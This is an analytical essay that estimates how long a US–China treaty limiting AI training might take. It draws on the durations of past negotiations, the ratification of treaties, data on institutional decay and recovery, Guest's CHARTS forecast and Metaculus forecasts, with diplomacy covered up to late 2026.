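The selection bias in Simonelli's data also affects Moser and Rose's 88 agreements, the 198 trade agreements and the Peterson Institute's 20. All of these samples measure how long successful talks took, and even a sophisticated model can't use them to estimate how often talks succeed.

Konken and Lee (2020), in *What Can We Learn from Failed Economic Negotiations?*, tried to count the missing cases for the United States and Canada. They included every trade or investment treaty that the governments had publicly announced and met to negotiate at least once. Where talks had simply faded away, they generally counted them as failed if the parties had not met for 18 months and had no stated plan to meet in the next twelve. About half of the trade negotiations failed, as did about a third of those over investment treaties. (Their introduction has 18 failures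 and 16 successes for American trade talks, while their results table has the reverse. Either way, it is about half.)

A rule that counts a negotiation as failed only when its meetings stop can miss one that continues without progress. The Doha round, for example, would not count as a failure, because its committees still meet.

Of the 20 American deals, 14 (70%) were signed within 18 months. If only half of all such talks end in a deal, the chance of a signature within 18 months of launch falls to about 35%, and the chance of ever reaching one is 50%. A government that planned on the 70% would therefore miss the 18-month mark about twice as often as it expected. These estimates are rough, because the two counts cover somewhat different agreements and periods.

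Konken and Lee trace many of the failures to changes of leadership, in which a new president or prime minister drops talks that served a predecessor's plans. Canada and India held their tenth round of trade talks in 2017, after both countries had changed leaders, and then abandoned the effort. Outside events ended other talks. The United States broke off talks on an investment treaty with Russia in 2014 over Crimea, and with China in 1989 after the killings around Tiananmen Square. Long negotiations span more elections and more crises, so a feature that slows talks down probably also makes them more likely to fail. Samples that include only signed agreements would then understate the harm that feature does.

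Selection also happens before talks begin. Lechner and Wüthrich found that countries were more likely to open trade talks with partners whose earlier agreements resembled their own. The negotiations that begin are therefore easier than negotiations between a random pair of governments would be. This matters for the control of a dangerous technology if the governments that must agree are rivals who would not normally choose each other as partners.

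### From signature to legal force

Most agreements still need approval at home after they are signed. In 14 of the 20 American trade deals that Apollo lists, the period from signature to implementation was longer than the negotiations. The deals took an average of 45 months from launch to implementation, about 27 of them after signature. The time after signature ranged from 6 to 65 months, with a median of 20.

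Deals that were negotiated quickly did not always take effect quickly. One deal took 13 months to sign and 56 more to implement, while another took 30 months to sign and only 6 more to implement. The agreement with Jordan was signed fastest, in four months, but took another 14 to implement. The sample includes only deals that took effect, so these figures have the same selection problem as the durations of talks, although a smaller one. Konken and Lee found that trade and investment agreements rarely fail once negotiated. The exception among signed American trade agreements was the Trans-Pacific Partnership, from which the Trump administration withdrew in 2017. Ratification of Canadian trade agreements typically took two to three years.

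Agreements with many members also have to wait for enough of them to ratify. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, concluded in Bali in 2013, needed ratification by two thirds of members. Two years later, only 63 had ratified it, according to ECIPE, and it took effect in February 2017, more than three years after its conclusion. A forecaster who counted only the time up to 2013 would have missed the years governments took to approve a deal that they had all accepted and that was mostly about customs paperwork.

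The treaties that limit weapons and ozone-depleting chemicals took about as long as the trade deals to go from signature to entry into force. New START took 10 months, the Montreal Protocol 15, the NPT and the cluster munitions convention 20 each, the Biological Weapons Convention 35 and the Chemical Weapons Convention 51. A seventh treaty, the comprehensive test ban, is still not in force after 30 years. With it included, the median is 20 months, the same as for the American trade deals. The match may be a coincidence, since the two samples are small and very different. Without better evidence, a forecaster could reasonably add about two years to an estimated signature date, and much more if any one of several reluctant governments can hold up the treaty's entry into force.

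## Data on how institutions decay and recover

No study measures the whole cycle in which an institution decays, recovers and perhaps decays again. Researchers have data on how quickly weak states improve, how often countries recover from a turn towards autocracy, how many arms control agreements provide for inspectors, and how long international organisations and states survive. None of these data sets tracks inspectorates, so a forecaster has to use data on other kinds of institutions.

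### How fast weak states improve

The best-known recovery figures appear in the World Bank's *World Development Report 2011*, which covers countries with repeated civil wars and violent crime. The report concludes that creating legitimate institutions in these countries takes a generation. Its figures come from a background paper, *Fragile States* (2010), in which Pritchett and de Weijer estimated how long a typical fragile state would need to reach a level of government good enough for stability. They took the average score of current fragile states on several ratings, chose a modest threshold for each rating, and divided the gap between score and threshold by an assumed yearly rate of improvement.

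On corruption, for example, fragile states scored 1.8 on a scale from zero (worst) to six, and the threshold was 3.5, about the level of Botswana or Vietnam. The 20 countries that improved fastest gained an average of about 0.062 points a year. At that pace, fragile states would reach the threshold in about 27 years ((3.5 − 1.8) ÷ 0.062). At Indonesia's pace of about 0.119 points a year, the fastest of any country that crossed the threshold, they would take about 14 years.

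| Rating | Fragile states' average | Threshold | Years at the pace of the fastest 20 | Years at the pace of the fastest country to cross the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic quality (0 to 4) | 1.0 | 2.5 | 20 | 12 |
| Corruption (0 to 6) | 1.8 | 3.5 | 27 | 14 |
| Military in politics (0 to 6) | 1.9 | 4.0 | 17 | 10 |
| Government effectiveness (−2.5 to 2.5) | −1.18 | 0.5 | 36 | 13 |
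| Control of corruption (−2.5 to 2.5) | −1.09 | 0.5 | 27 | 16 |
| Rule of law (−2.5 to 2.5) | −1.22 | 0.5 | 41 | 17 |

These figures show how long the improvement would take if a country kept up, for decades, a pace that others managed over a shorter period. The World Bank misleadingly describes them as the times that the fastest reformers of the 20th century took. The first three ratings cover about 25 years and the last three only 12, so nobody could have observed a country taking 27 or 41 years. Indonesia comes closest to a real case, as the only country in the sample that went from below 1.8 to above 3.5 on corruption.

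Estimates of how long fragile states would take to improve depend heavily on the assumed pace. For bureaucratic quality, Pritchett and de Weijer estimate 12 years at the pace of Guyana, the fastest country, and 20 years at the pace of the fastest 20. The estimate rises to 75 years at the best long-run pace that fragile states can have averaged since independence, and to 116 years at the average pace of other countries. Fragile states would never reach the target at their recent pace, because their scores were falling.

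Pritchett and de Weijer chose these 20 countries because they had improved fastest, and call the resulting scenario "massively optimistic". The countries' average time is therefore a lower bound on how long a typical weak state should expect to take. At the average pace of non-fragile countries, a fragile state would never reach the corruption threshold, because those countries made no progress on average.

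Chance also makes the fastest-improving countries look faster than they were. Suppose that 100 governments never change, but their measured scores drift at random. The 20 with the largest gains will appear to have improved by an average of about 1.4 standard deviations. Some of the fastest were also recovering from a catastrophe. Iraq's regulatory quality score rose faster than any other country's between 1996 and 2008, but in 2008 it was still as low as the average fragile state's.

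The bound applies only to the typical case. Some of the 20 must have taken less time than the group's average, and a government that starts in a better position than a fragile state has less to improve.

### The capability trap

Most weak states were getting weaker. Andrews, Pritchett and Woolcock (2016), in *The Big Stuck in State Capability for Policy Implementation*, combined three ratings of 102 developing countries into a scale on which Somalia is close to zero and Singapore close to ten. They rated 49 of the countries weak or very weak, and 36 of those had declined since 1996, as had 31 of the 45 in the middle group. They call this a capability trap, in which a government can't carry out its tasks and further attempts of the same kind don't help.

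If the trends continued, only three of the 49 countries in the weak group would reach strong capability this century. Andrews and colleagues set the threshold for strong capability just above Uruguay's score, well below that of the typical rich country. A country at the top of the weak group would need 78 years to reach it, even at a pace that only one country in ten exceeded. This is much longer than the World Bank's 27 years, partly because the target is higher. Andrews and colleagues stress that such figures are arithmetic, not forecasts. They also acknowledge that the number of falling scores in the weak group partly reflects how the group is defined, because a country whose rating has fallen for 16 years is more likely to end up in it.

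Even so, a forecaster who uses the 27-year figure assumes that recovery has begun, but in almost three quarters of the weak states it had not.

Reform can also change how an institution looks without changing what it does. Pritchett and de Weijer compare this to harmless flies that have evolved to look like bees. A government can create a police force with ranks, uniforms and an organisation chart far more easily than one that enforces the law. They concede that the ratings may partly reflect appearances.

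Andrews and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how widely compliance can vary among countries that signed the same treaty. Researchers sent ten deliberately misaddressed letters to each of 159 countries, all of which had signed a convention requiring them to return such letters within 30 days. Finland, Norway and Uruguay returned all ten within 90 days, and 25 countries returned none. A forecaster who used the signing date as the date of control would have missed these differences.

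These ratings describe whole governments, and a single agency can be much better than the government around it. India put a spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 2014 while struggling to provide basic health care and schooling. Restoring one inspectorate could therefore take much less than 27 years, particularly if it used to work well and some of its experienced staff remain. Many fragile states never had the capability they are trying to reach, so their record mostly shows how long it takes to build a capability rather than restore one.

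### Recovery from democratic decline

Countries that turn away from democracy and come back fit the strict sense of recovery more closely, because they have an earlier level to return to. V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, rates countries' level of democracy every year. Its figures suggest that democracies that start to decline usually break down. Of the 64 declines that began in democracies between 1994 and 2023, 49 had a known outcome, and 41 of those (84%) ended in breakdown. The other 15 were unfinished, so the final share for all 64 could be anywhere from 64% to 88%.

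Recovery is also common. *When Autocratization is Reversed* (Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues, 2024) found 98 turnarounds in 65 countries between 1900 and 2022, each a substantial decline in democracy followed closely by a substantial recovery. Some of these countries were autocracies throughout and became harsher and then milder. Overall, 48% of declines turned around, and the share was 70% for declines in the last 30 years. On average, the turn came about five years after the decline began, and 93% of turnarounds restored or exceeded the earlier level of democracy.

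The five-year figure, though far shorter than 27 years, covers only the time to the turning point. Complete episodes, from the start of the decline to the end of the recovery, take longer. *The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) dates Costa Rica's to 1948–54, Argentina's to 1966–74 and South Korea's to 2008–17, so these three lasted six to nine years.

The definition also leaves out recoveries that start late. Nord and colleagues count a turnaround only if the recovery begins within five years of the end of the decline. They treat Ghana's coup of 1981 and its democratisation from 1992 as separate events, because by then the new regime had reshaped the country's institutions. This makes sense for a study of how people resist a would-be autocrat. But it means the average covers only countries that began to recover soon after their decline ended, so a forecaster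 can't apply it to an institution captured long ago.

According to V-Dem, no democracy has returned to its previous level after a decline of more than ten years, with the possible exception of Bolivia. V-Dem attributes this to autocrats consolidating their power over time. Another explanation may be that the countries best placed to recover do so early, leaving only the hard cases after ten years.

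Chong and Gradstein's *Democratic Backsliding and Recovery* gives some support to the second explanation. It uses V-Dem data on 202 countries from 1900 to 2024 and finds that autocracies' apparent advantage in durability largely disappears after accounting for historical composition, broadly the mix of regimes and periods in the data. Acting early is valuable in itself if consolidation explains the pattern, but if the mix of cases explains it, acting early in a hard case may achieve little.

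### Whether recoveries last

Bianchi and colleagues checked whether recoveries lasted in countries that had gone from democracy to autocracy and back. They counted a recovery as lasting if the country's score on V-Dem's 0-to-1 scale did not fall by more than 0.05 over the following five years. Before 1994, 82% of recoveries to roughly the earlier level lasted. Since then only two have, those of Malawi and Mali, and both countries were no longer democracies by the sixth year.

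Bianchi and colleagues put the recent success rate at 10.5%, or two in 19. They list 21 recoveries since 1994, but five ended in 2022, the last year of the data, which is too late to judge them. Leaving those out gives two in 16, or 12.5%, which hardly changes the conclusion. The test is strict, since a country can fail it by losing 0.05 points and still be a democracy. The recent figure therefore measures how often countries hold steady after a recovery, and fewer will have collapsed completely than failed the test.

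Recoveries can fail because those who captured the institutions leave loyalists and laws behind. In Poland, the party that lost power in 2023 had filled the Constitutional Tribunal with its supporters, and the tribunal then obstructed the new government's reforms. Removing loyalists through due process is slow, but breaking the rules to remove them weakens the rule of law that the government wants to restore.

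Reformers may also decide to keep the powers they inherit. Hakainde Hichilema, whose predecessor had jailed him, won Zambia's presidency in 2021. He began with reforms but later prevented opposition parties from organising. In Sri Lanka, Maithripala Sirisena won the presidency in 2015 on a promise to limit its powers. Three years later he dismissed the prime minister and gave the job to the former president he had defeated.

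Bianchi and colleagues add that foreign governments now use less money and diplomatic pressure to support democracy. That may help explain why recoveries lasted longer before 1994, although the earlier cases were also of a different kind. The Netherlands, for example, recovered from wartime occupation, which presumably left fewer loyalists in office than an elected government does after two terms.

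Pritchett and de Weijer describe how demanding too much of an institution too early can also undo its recovery. This could happen to a repaired inspectorate if governments gave it a large new mandate in its first year.

In the World Bank's figures on civil war, 90% of new outbreaks of violence in the 2000s came in countries with a previous conflict, up from 43% in the 1960s. These percentages don't measure the chance that a peace will fail. To estimate that, a researcher would have to start with every country that had ended a war and count how many returned to it. The share also tends to rise over time because the count of previous conflicts begins in 1945, so the pool of countries with a past conflict can only grow.

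### Arms control agreements and their inspectors

There is less evidence on decay in arms control. Wan and colleagues examined 128 agreements dating from 1817 to 2021, and the largest group, nearly 40%, had no oversight.

Wan and colleagues also counted new agreements that included independent verification. Governments reached 17 in the 1990s, none in the 2000s and two in the 2010s, one of which was New START. The researchers conclude that verified compliance has been declining for thirty years.

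The counts cover new agreements, so they don't measure whether older ones have decayed. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, dates from the 1990s and still has its inspectors. Measuring decay would require knowing when inspections stopped under each verified agreement. Wan and colleagues name only two that have ended, New START and the INF Treaty, which collapsed in 2019. The 40% figure doesn't measure decay either if governments left oversight out of those agreements from the start.

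The drop from 17 to zero is still too large to be chance. If verified agreements had arrived independently at a constant rate of 8.5 per decade, the probability of a decade with none would be about one in 5,000. They did not arrive independently, since the end of the Cold War made many of them possible at once. Wan and colleagues argue that verification requires trust between rivals at a moment when both are highly vulnerable. If so, governments that lose an inspection system may have to wait for such a moment to return, and the data contain only one. (The analysis came out of a two-day research event in April 2026, so later work may well revise the counts.)

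### How long organisations and states survive

International organisations have a longer record. Governments founded 561 of them between 1815 and 2005, and 218 (39%) had ceased to exist by 2015. Those 218 lasted 23 years on average, and about half of them ended within 20 years. The average leaves out the 343 survivors, some of them more than a century old, so it is not the life expectancy of an international organisation.

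Organisations die at higher rates around upheavals. In the 1940s, 29% of organisations died, compared with 5% in the 1980s and 18% in the 1990s, after the Cold War ended. Organisations with global membership have survived much better than regional ones. Technical and scientific bodies have also done well, while security organisations have the worst record, although that difference is statistically significant only if an organisation with a successor counts as a survivor. An inspectorate for a dangerous technology would be both a technical body and a security organisation, so it is unclear which record applies.

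The death of an organisation is also a poor measure of corruption. Almost half of the organisations that died merged with another or passed their work to a successor, so governments often went on cooperating. Others survive in name only, and about half of international economic organisations are either dead or barely active. The Arab Maghreb Union, a group of North African states, stopped meeting in 1994 and resumed its activities in 2012. Researchers usually count an organisation as dead after ten years without activity, so they would have counted this one as dead eight years before it revived.

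International organisations have the highest risk of death in their first three decades, and the risk settles at a lower level after about fifty years. For states, the risk appears to rise with age. *The vulnerability of aging states*, a study led by Marten Scheffer of Wageningen University, analysed premodern states with the methods that medical researchers use to study human deaths. The sample contained 324 states from five millennia, according to Washington State University's *Aging societies more vulnerable to collapse* (2023). The risk that a state would end rose over its first 200 years and then levelled off, and a few states lasted for millennia.

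In the Weibull model, k is below one for international organisations and above one for young states, so a forecaster can't assume that institutions in general grow either sturdier or weaker with time. According to the University of Exeter, Scheffer thinks the forces that destabilised past societies still matter, even though modern states differ from premodern ones in many ways. That may be right for states, but a kingdom that fell to conquest after 200 years may have been thoroughly corrupt for most of that time, so its lifespan is weak evidence about how long inspectors stay honest.

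### Claims of regular cycles

Scheffer's results count against the idea that states have a fixed lifespan. If they had one, the risk of collapse would climb steeply as they approached it, but the risk levels off at 200 years. Some writers look for a rhythm in history, and an article published by Resilience links Scheffer's figure to another study in which the average premodern state lasted 201 years. However, that figure is an average lifespan, while Scheffer's is the age at which the risk stops rising.

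For more recent regimes, Nord and colleagues cite the political scientist Henry Hale, who described "regular and reasonably predictable cycles" between democracy and autocracy in post-communist countries. Other scholars attribute the same swings to weak states and parties, which would make the swings frequent but not regular. About half of all declines since 1900 did not lead to a prompt recovery, so a forecast that assumed one would often be wrong.

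### An illustration of repeated repair

If control breaks down more than once, lasting control can take far longer to achieve than any single repair. A simple model illustrates this, but its results are not forecasts because its inputs are partly guesses.

Suppose that a repair takes D years. With probability p, the control it restores is permanent. Otherwise control lasts U years and breaks down, and a new repair begins. Let W be the expected wait, from the start of a repair, until control that lasts. Every attempt takes D years, and with probability 1 − p the world then gets U years of temporary control and is back where it started:

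W = D + (1 − p)(U + W)

Solving for W gives

W = D/p + U(1 − p)/p

With D = 27, U = 30 and p = 1/3, the expected wait is 81 + 60 = 141 years. With p = 1/2 it is 54 + 30 = 84 years.

| D (years) | U (years) | p | Expected wait (years) | Median wait (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 30 | 1/2 | 84 | 27 |
| 27 | 30 | 1/3 | 141 | 84 |
| 14 | 30 | 1/3 | 102 | 58 |
| 41 | 30 | 1/3 | 183 | 112 |
| 5 | 5 | 1/8 | 75 | 55 |

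A few very long waits pull the average up. When p is 1/2, half of all cases end with the first repair, after 27 years, but the average wait is 84 years. Some of the wait is also not dangerous, since 60 of the 141 years are spent under temporary control.

The 27 years used for D is the World Bank's figure for corruption. It is based on the pace of the fastest 20 countries and describes whole states that start from a very low level. It also leaves out any delay before repair begins. If repair began ten years after each breakdown, D would in effect be 37, and the expected wait with p = 1/3 would rise from 141 years to 171.

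The value of 30 years for U is a round number, because no data set measures how long repaired control lasts. It roughly matches the age by which international organisations have passed their riskiest period. It is longer than the 23 years that failed organisations lasted, and much longer than recent democratic recoveries have lasted.

The values of p have the weakest basis. An institution that works today may still fail later, so nobody can observe that a recovery is permanent, and 1/3 and 1/2 are assumptions. The last row of the table instead uses data on democratic recoveries, with five years to the turning point, five years before a relapse and two lasting recoveries in 16. Even this row is generous, because it counts Malawi and Mali as permanent successes. If few recoveries last, the wait for a lasting one can be long even when each recovery is quick.

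The model also keeps p the same after every failure. In practice, p could rise if governments learn from each breakdown. Bianchi and colleagues fear instead that each authoritarian episode may make the next recovery less likely. If p started at 1/3 and halved after every failure, there would be about a 47% chance that control never became permanent, so the expected wait would be infinite.

Past survival rates may not carry over to a world with much more advanced AI. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI able to do any task as well and as cheaply as a human would make it feasible to build institutions that pursue the same goals for millions of years. One of its examples is an institution that enforces a ban on weapons of mass destruction. Such an institution would bring p close to one, but the same methods could also preserve a captured institution, which might then never be repaired. The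 paper argues that such institutions would be feasible, not that they are likely, and its argument assumes that developers can reliably give AI systems the goals they intend and that most of the world's economic and military powers agree to set the institution up.

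## Forecasts of an AI agreement built on past durations

In 2023 Oliver Guest, a researcher at the think tank Rethink Priorities, used the lengths of past negotiations to forecast how long the United States and China would take to agree on limits to AI training. His forecast is the fullest example of the method because he published the reference classes, their weights and his reasons for adjusting the result.

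Guest had a particular agreement in mind, CHARTS (Collaborative Handling of Artificial intelligence Risks with Training Standards). Its members would ban the training runs most likely to produce AI that is powerful but does not pursue the goals its developers intended. They would judge a run's danger by signs such as how much computing power it uses. Chips would log their own activity, inspectors would visit data centres, and members would stop selling AI chips to non-member countries.

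Guest's forecast starts from a risk awareness moment, which Guest's *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* defines as the point after which the relevant people are so worried about extreme risks from AI that extreme measures become "possible, though not inevitable". If the two governments negotiate seriously, which Guest thinks is about 40% likely, Guest expects a signed agreement to take about four years from that point, with a 90% range of two to eight.

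### Five reference classes and their average

| Reference class | Weight | Mean (years) | Weight × mean | What the clock measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties on strategic nuclear arms | 10% | 3.4 | 0.34 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| First agreements to cover key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 | 0.78 | Start of formal talks to signature |
| IAEA safeguards agreements with richer countries | 20% | 9.4 | 1.88 | Joining the NPT to entry into force |
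| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 | 0.58 | First written proposal to signature |
| Multilateral security agreements since 1945 that a great power proposed | 30% | 3.2 | 0.96 | First written proposal to signature |
| Weighted average | 100% | | 4.54 | |

(Guest first published this table with the longest duration in each class where the mean should have been, and later corrected it.)

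Most of the weights hardly affect the forecast, although they look like its most arbitrary part. If all five classes had the same weight, the average would be 22.8 ÷ 5 = 4.56 years, which differs from the forecast's weighted average by about a week. Four of the classes have means between 2.9 and 3.9 years, so moving weight among them changes little.

The exception is the weight on the safeguards agreements, which have 20% of the weight but contribute 41% of the total. The weighted average of the other four is 2.66 ÷ 0.8 = 3.3 years. Each ten percentage points of weight on safeguards adds about 0.6 years, so a weight of 40% would give 5.8 years.

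### Why safeguards agreements took so long

Countries that join the NPT without nuclear weapons must conclude an agreement with the IAEA that lets its inspectors check their nuclear material. Guest left out low-income countries because they are less able to build a bomb. Even among the richer countries, the average wait for an agreement was 9.4 years.

The NPT required countries that joined after its first months to begin talks with the IAEA by the day they joined and to bring the agreement into force within 18 months. The average wait was about six times that limit. Japan took 18 months, while Saudi Arabia took a little over 20 years. Saudi Arabia had very little nuclear material to inspect, so neither side had much reason to hurry. Difficult bargaining can't explain most of the difference, since the IAEA had settled on a standard text in the early 1970s.

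That is a good reason to leave the class out, because Guest is forecasting what frightened governments would do, and many of the long waits come from governments that were not worried. On the other hand, this is the only one of the five classes made up entirely of agreements to admit inspectors, and admitting inspectors would probably be the hardest part of CHARTS. Almost 13 years passed between the first working group on chemical weapons and signature, which also suggests that inspection takes time. A weight of 20% is a reasonable compromise, but it affects the forecast more than all the other weights together.

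### Mismatched clocks and overlapping classes

Guest describes the 4.5-year average as the time from the start of formal talks to signature, but only 30% of the weight is on classes timed that way. The two multilateral classes use Simonelli's data, which start at the first written proposal, and the safeguards class includes ratification. The average therefore probably overstates the length of formal talks, but calculating by how much would require the individual dates.

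The final forecast starts instead from the risk awareness moment. Guest expects talks to begin only months after that moment, because governments would see the matter as urgent. Past cases are mixed. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)* lists the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 as an event that contributed to such a moment for nuclear weapons. The partial test ban followed within ten months, but negotiations on the NPT did not begin in earnest until 1965. Governments began to negotiate limits on CFCs 19 months after British scientists reported the loss of Antarctic ozone in May 1985.

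Guest lowered the estimate from 4.5 years to four mainly because fear of catastrophe should make leaders act faster than they did in the past cases. But governments might deliberately go slowly to keep their options open while they learn which safety measures work best.

Guest's adjustment from 4.5 years to four is smaller than it looks, because 4.5 is a mean and four is the median of a range with a longer tail on the high side. A distribution of the shape Guest describes, with a median of four years and a 90% range of two to eight, has a mean of 4.4 years. Guest therefore cut the mean by about two months, plus whatever time passes before talks begin.

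The classes also overlap. Every agreement in the last class is also in the fourth, and half the total weight rests on Simonelli's data. The overlap has little effect on the average, because the two means are so close, but it does affect the range. Guest calculated a 90% range of 2.1 to 9.4 years for the weighted average and warned that the calculation wrongly treated the classes as independent, which makes the outcomes look less varied than they are.

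Averaging can narrow a range even when the classes really are independent. Suppose the calculation draws one duration from each class and takes the weighted average of the five. Long and short draws partly cancel. If the classes were independent and equally spread, the average would vary only 47% as much as a single draw:

√(0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.3²) = √0.22 = 0.47

Because the United States and China would be negotiating a single agreement, a better method than averaging five durations is to pick one class at random according to the weights and draw a single duration from it. One draw in five would come from the safeguards class, which includes waits of 15 or 20 years. Guest tried to correct for the overlap by judgement, but the final range of two to eight years is slightly narrower than the calculated one.

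### From a duration to a probability

Governments that want an agreement before AI becomes too dangerous to control need to know the chance of reaching one within a given time. Guest did not calculate this, but the published range is enough to calculate it.

Guest imagined a roughly lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Two years is half the median and eight years is twice the median, so the range fits this shape exactly. In a bell curve, 5% of outcomes lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the middle. The standard deviation of the logarithm is therefore

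σ = ln(8 ÷ 4) ÷ 1.645 = 0.42

For a window of three years, the chance that talks finish in time is

P = Φ(ln(3 ÷ 4) ÷ 0.42) = Φ(−0.68) = 25%

where Φ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given number of standard deviations. Multiplying by the 40% chance that serious talks begin gives 10%.

| Years available after the risk awareness moment | Chance that serious talks finish in time | Chance including the 40% |
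|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 83% | 33% |
| 8 | 95% | 38% |

The choice of reference classes matters much more here than it did for the average. If a forecaster drops just one class, the safeguards agreements, and makes the same proportional adjustment, the median falls from 4 years to 2.9. The chance of finishing within three years roughly doubles, from 25% to 52%, and so does the overall chance, from 10% to 21%.

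The fitted curve also understates the chance of a very quick agreement, putting a signature within one year at about one in 2,000. New START, which is in Guest's first class, was signed about a year after its first round of talks. Its negotiators could copy from START I, and an AI agreement would have no such model, but one in 2,000 is still hard to defend.

The 40% figure has a weaker basis than the four-year figure. Guest thought the most likely route was for the United States and its allies to agree informally on what they wanted and then negotiate with China. Guest gave the first step a 60% chance of success and the second a 70% chance if the first succeeds, for a combined chance of 42%. Both estimates are inside-view judgements, because Guest found no suitable data on how often proposed agreements come about. Guest made them on the assumption that policy elites and the general public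 in both countries have had a risk awareness moment, and that people worried about the long-term dangers of AI push hard for the agreement.

Guest also assumes that serious talks always succeed eventually unless a catastrophe comes first. Konken and Lee found that about half of American and Canadian trade talks failed, which suggests that this assumption is too optimistic. If half of serious AI talks also failed, the chance of an agreement within three years would drop from 10% to 5%. Governments that fear a catastrophe may be less willing to give up than governments that want cheaper imports, so the chance could fall by less than half.

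Guest thinks it is about 70% likely that within six months of signature an AI agreement would be in force or governments would mostly be following it informally. The seven treaties timed earlier took a median of 20 months, but treaties between the superpowers have mostly been faster. The partial test ban took two months to enter into force, SALT I about four, the INF Treaty just under six, New START ten, and START I more than three years. Three of these five (60%) took less than six months, which is close to Guest's estimate. However, none of them had to wait for a new international inspectorate, and Guest expects that any long delay would come from complex verification. Guest's main recommendation was therefore to develop ways of monitoring computing power in advance.

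### The Bristol follow-up

Guest left open whether governments would have enough time. A follow-up from the Bristol AI Safety Centre put the chance that they would at 40% or more.

The author considered only policy elites, citing a disputed study that found the preferences of average Americans had almost no effect on policy. Guest thought the public would probably need to be alarmed as well. The author estimated a 44% chance that a risk awareness moment was already under way among American elites and a 57% chance among Chinese elites (54% in the report's summary). If the moment had not yet come, the author gave it a 60% chance of arriving by 2026.

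The author initially expected negotiations to take one or two years after that, but deferred to Guest's estimate of four years because Guest had studied the matter more closely. Setting up the inspections would take another six to twelve months, or as little as one to three months if companies cooperated early.

The agreement would stop being useful if AI no longer needed large numbers of chips, if AI systems took political power, or if the economy came to depend on AI too heavily for governments to restrict it. The author thought the last of these could happen about two years before transformative AI, meaning AI that raises world economic growth from 2–3% a year to over 20%. The author based the arrival date of transformative AI on a review whose middle estimate was 2045.

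Those dates leave plenty of time for an agreement. A risk awareness moment in 2026, four years of talks and a year of preparation lead to working inspections in 2031, and the agreement would be useful until 2043. But if transformative AI came in 2030, the deadline would be 2028 and inspections would begin three years too late. Whether an agreement comes in time therefore depends far more on the pace of AI progress than on that of diplomacy. The Center for American Progress notes that a leading AI company has said its models are already helping to automate the development of their successors, which makes the early date harder to dismiss than when the Bristol paper was written.

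The Bristol estimate is a 40% chance that there would be enough time for an agreement, while Guest's is a 40% chance that governments would seriously try for one. If the two are independent, the chance of both is 16%. They may not be, because a dramatic advance in AI could both frighten governments into negotiating and leave them less time to do it.

### What forecasters on Metaculus expect

Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts, has asked several versions of the question. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) concerns a treaty that controls or monitors AI development. An almost identical question, *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development*, required only that both countries sign. *Forecasting AI Futures*, a Metaculus page that collects related forecasts, includes a later forecast for the first question.

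| Date of forecast | Event | Before 2030 | Before 2035 | Before 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | US and China sign a treaty | 35% | 59% | 71% |
| July 2025 | US and China are party to a treaty | 19% | 30% | 40% |
| August 2025 | US and China are party to a treaty | 16% | 25% | Not recorded |

A country can sign a treaty years before it becomes a party, so the signing question should have the higher forecasts. Delayed ratification might explain the gap for 2030, but it can hardly explain the 31-point gap for 2040, unless forecasters expected one of the two countries to sign and then refuse to ratify. The groups were also small, with 19 people on the signing question and 22 on the other in August, so a few revised forecasts could change the result substantially.

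The newest forecast, from June 2026, is for a more demanding event. Metaculus users gave a 9% chance that the United States and China would agree before 2029 to limit the development of frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models.

Converting the forecasts to yearly rates makes them easier to compare. A 9% chance over two and a half years corresponds to a rate of −ln(1 − 0.09) ÷ 2.5, or 3.8% a year. The August 2025 forecast of 16% before 2030 gives 4.0%. The January figure of 35% gives 8.6%. The other forecasts imply about one chance in 25 each year.

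Guest's distribution gives a similar probability for the near future. If a risk awareness moment had occurred in June 2026, the chance of a signed agreement before 2029 would be 13% × 40%, or about 5%. The Metaculus figure is somewhat higher, even though the Metaculus users did not assume that any such moment had occurred. This may be because they were also thinking of agreements much weaker than CHARTS.

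Forecasters are more hopeful about institutions that don't need China to take part. In July 2026, the forecast on Metaculus' *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* was 35% for a new body with at least three members from the G7 group of rich democracies. Users listed American opposition to international oversight among the factors against it, and among those in its favour, that AI disasters could force governments to cooperate.

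### AI diplomacy up to December 2026

The June forecast predates most of the diplomacy that a forecaster would now want to use. The first relevant understanding came in November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had resisted nuclear arms talks of any kind for months, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that the declaration was not a formal agreement.

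In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. Under the draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition that limits both AI research and the scale of AI training, with checks on compliance. The draft shows what an agreement could contain, but no government has proposed it, so it does not mark the start of the period that Simonelli measured. Scher and colleagues also argue that people who don't expect AI to escape human control might support a halt for other reasons, such as mass unemployment or misuse. If they are right, a coalition could form before alarm about extreme risks is widespread. Guest considered this possible only for weaker agreements.

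Official talks on AI safety had stopped by then and resumed only in 2026, after about two years. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators thought Washington wanted the talks because it feared losing its lead. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) describes a warning from a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster that safety talks could become another way to contain China's technology. Stalin's government had similar suspicions about the Baruch Plan.

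The US and Chinese governments held their first AI dialogue under Trump in September, even as he publicly rejected guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). At the summit in Washington a few days later, they agreed to a regular dialogue on "risks and benefits", with the next meeting due by November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. It was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) found no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

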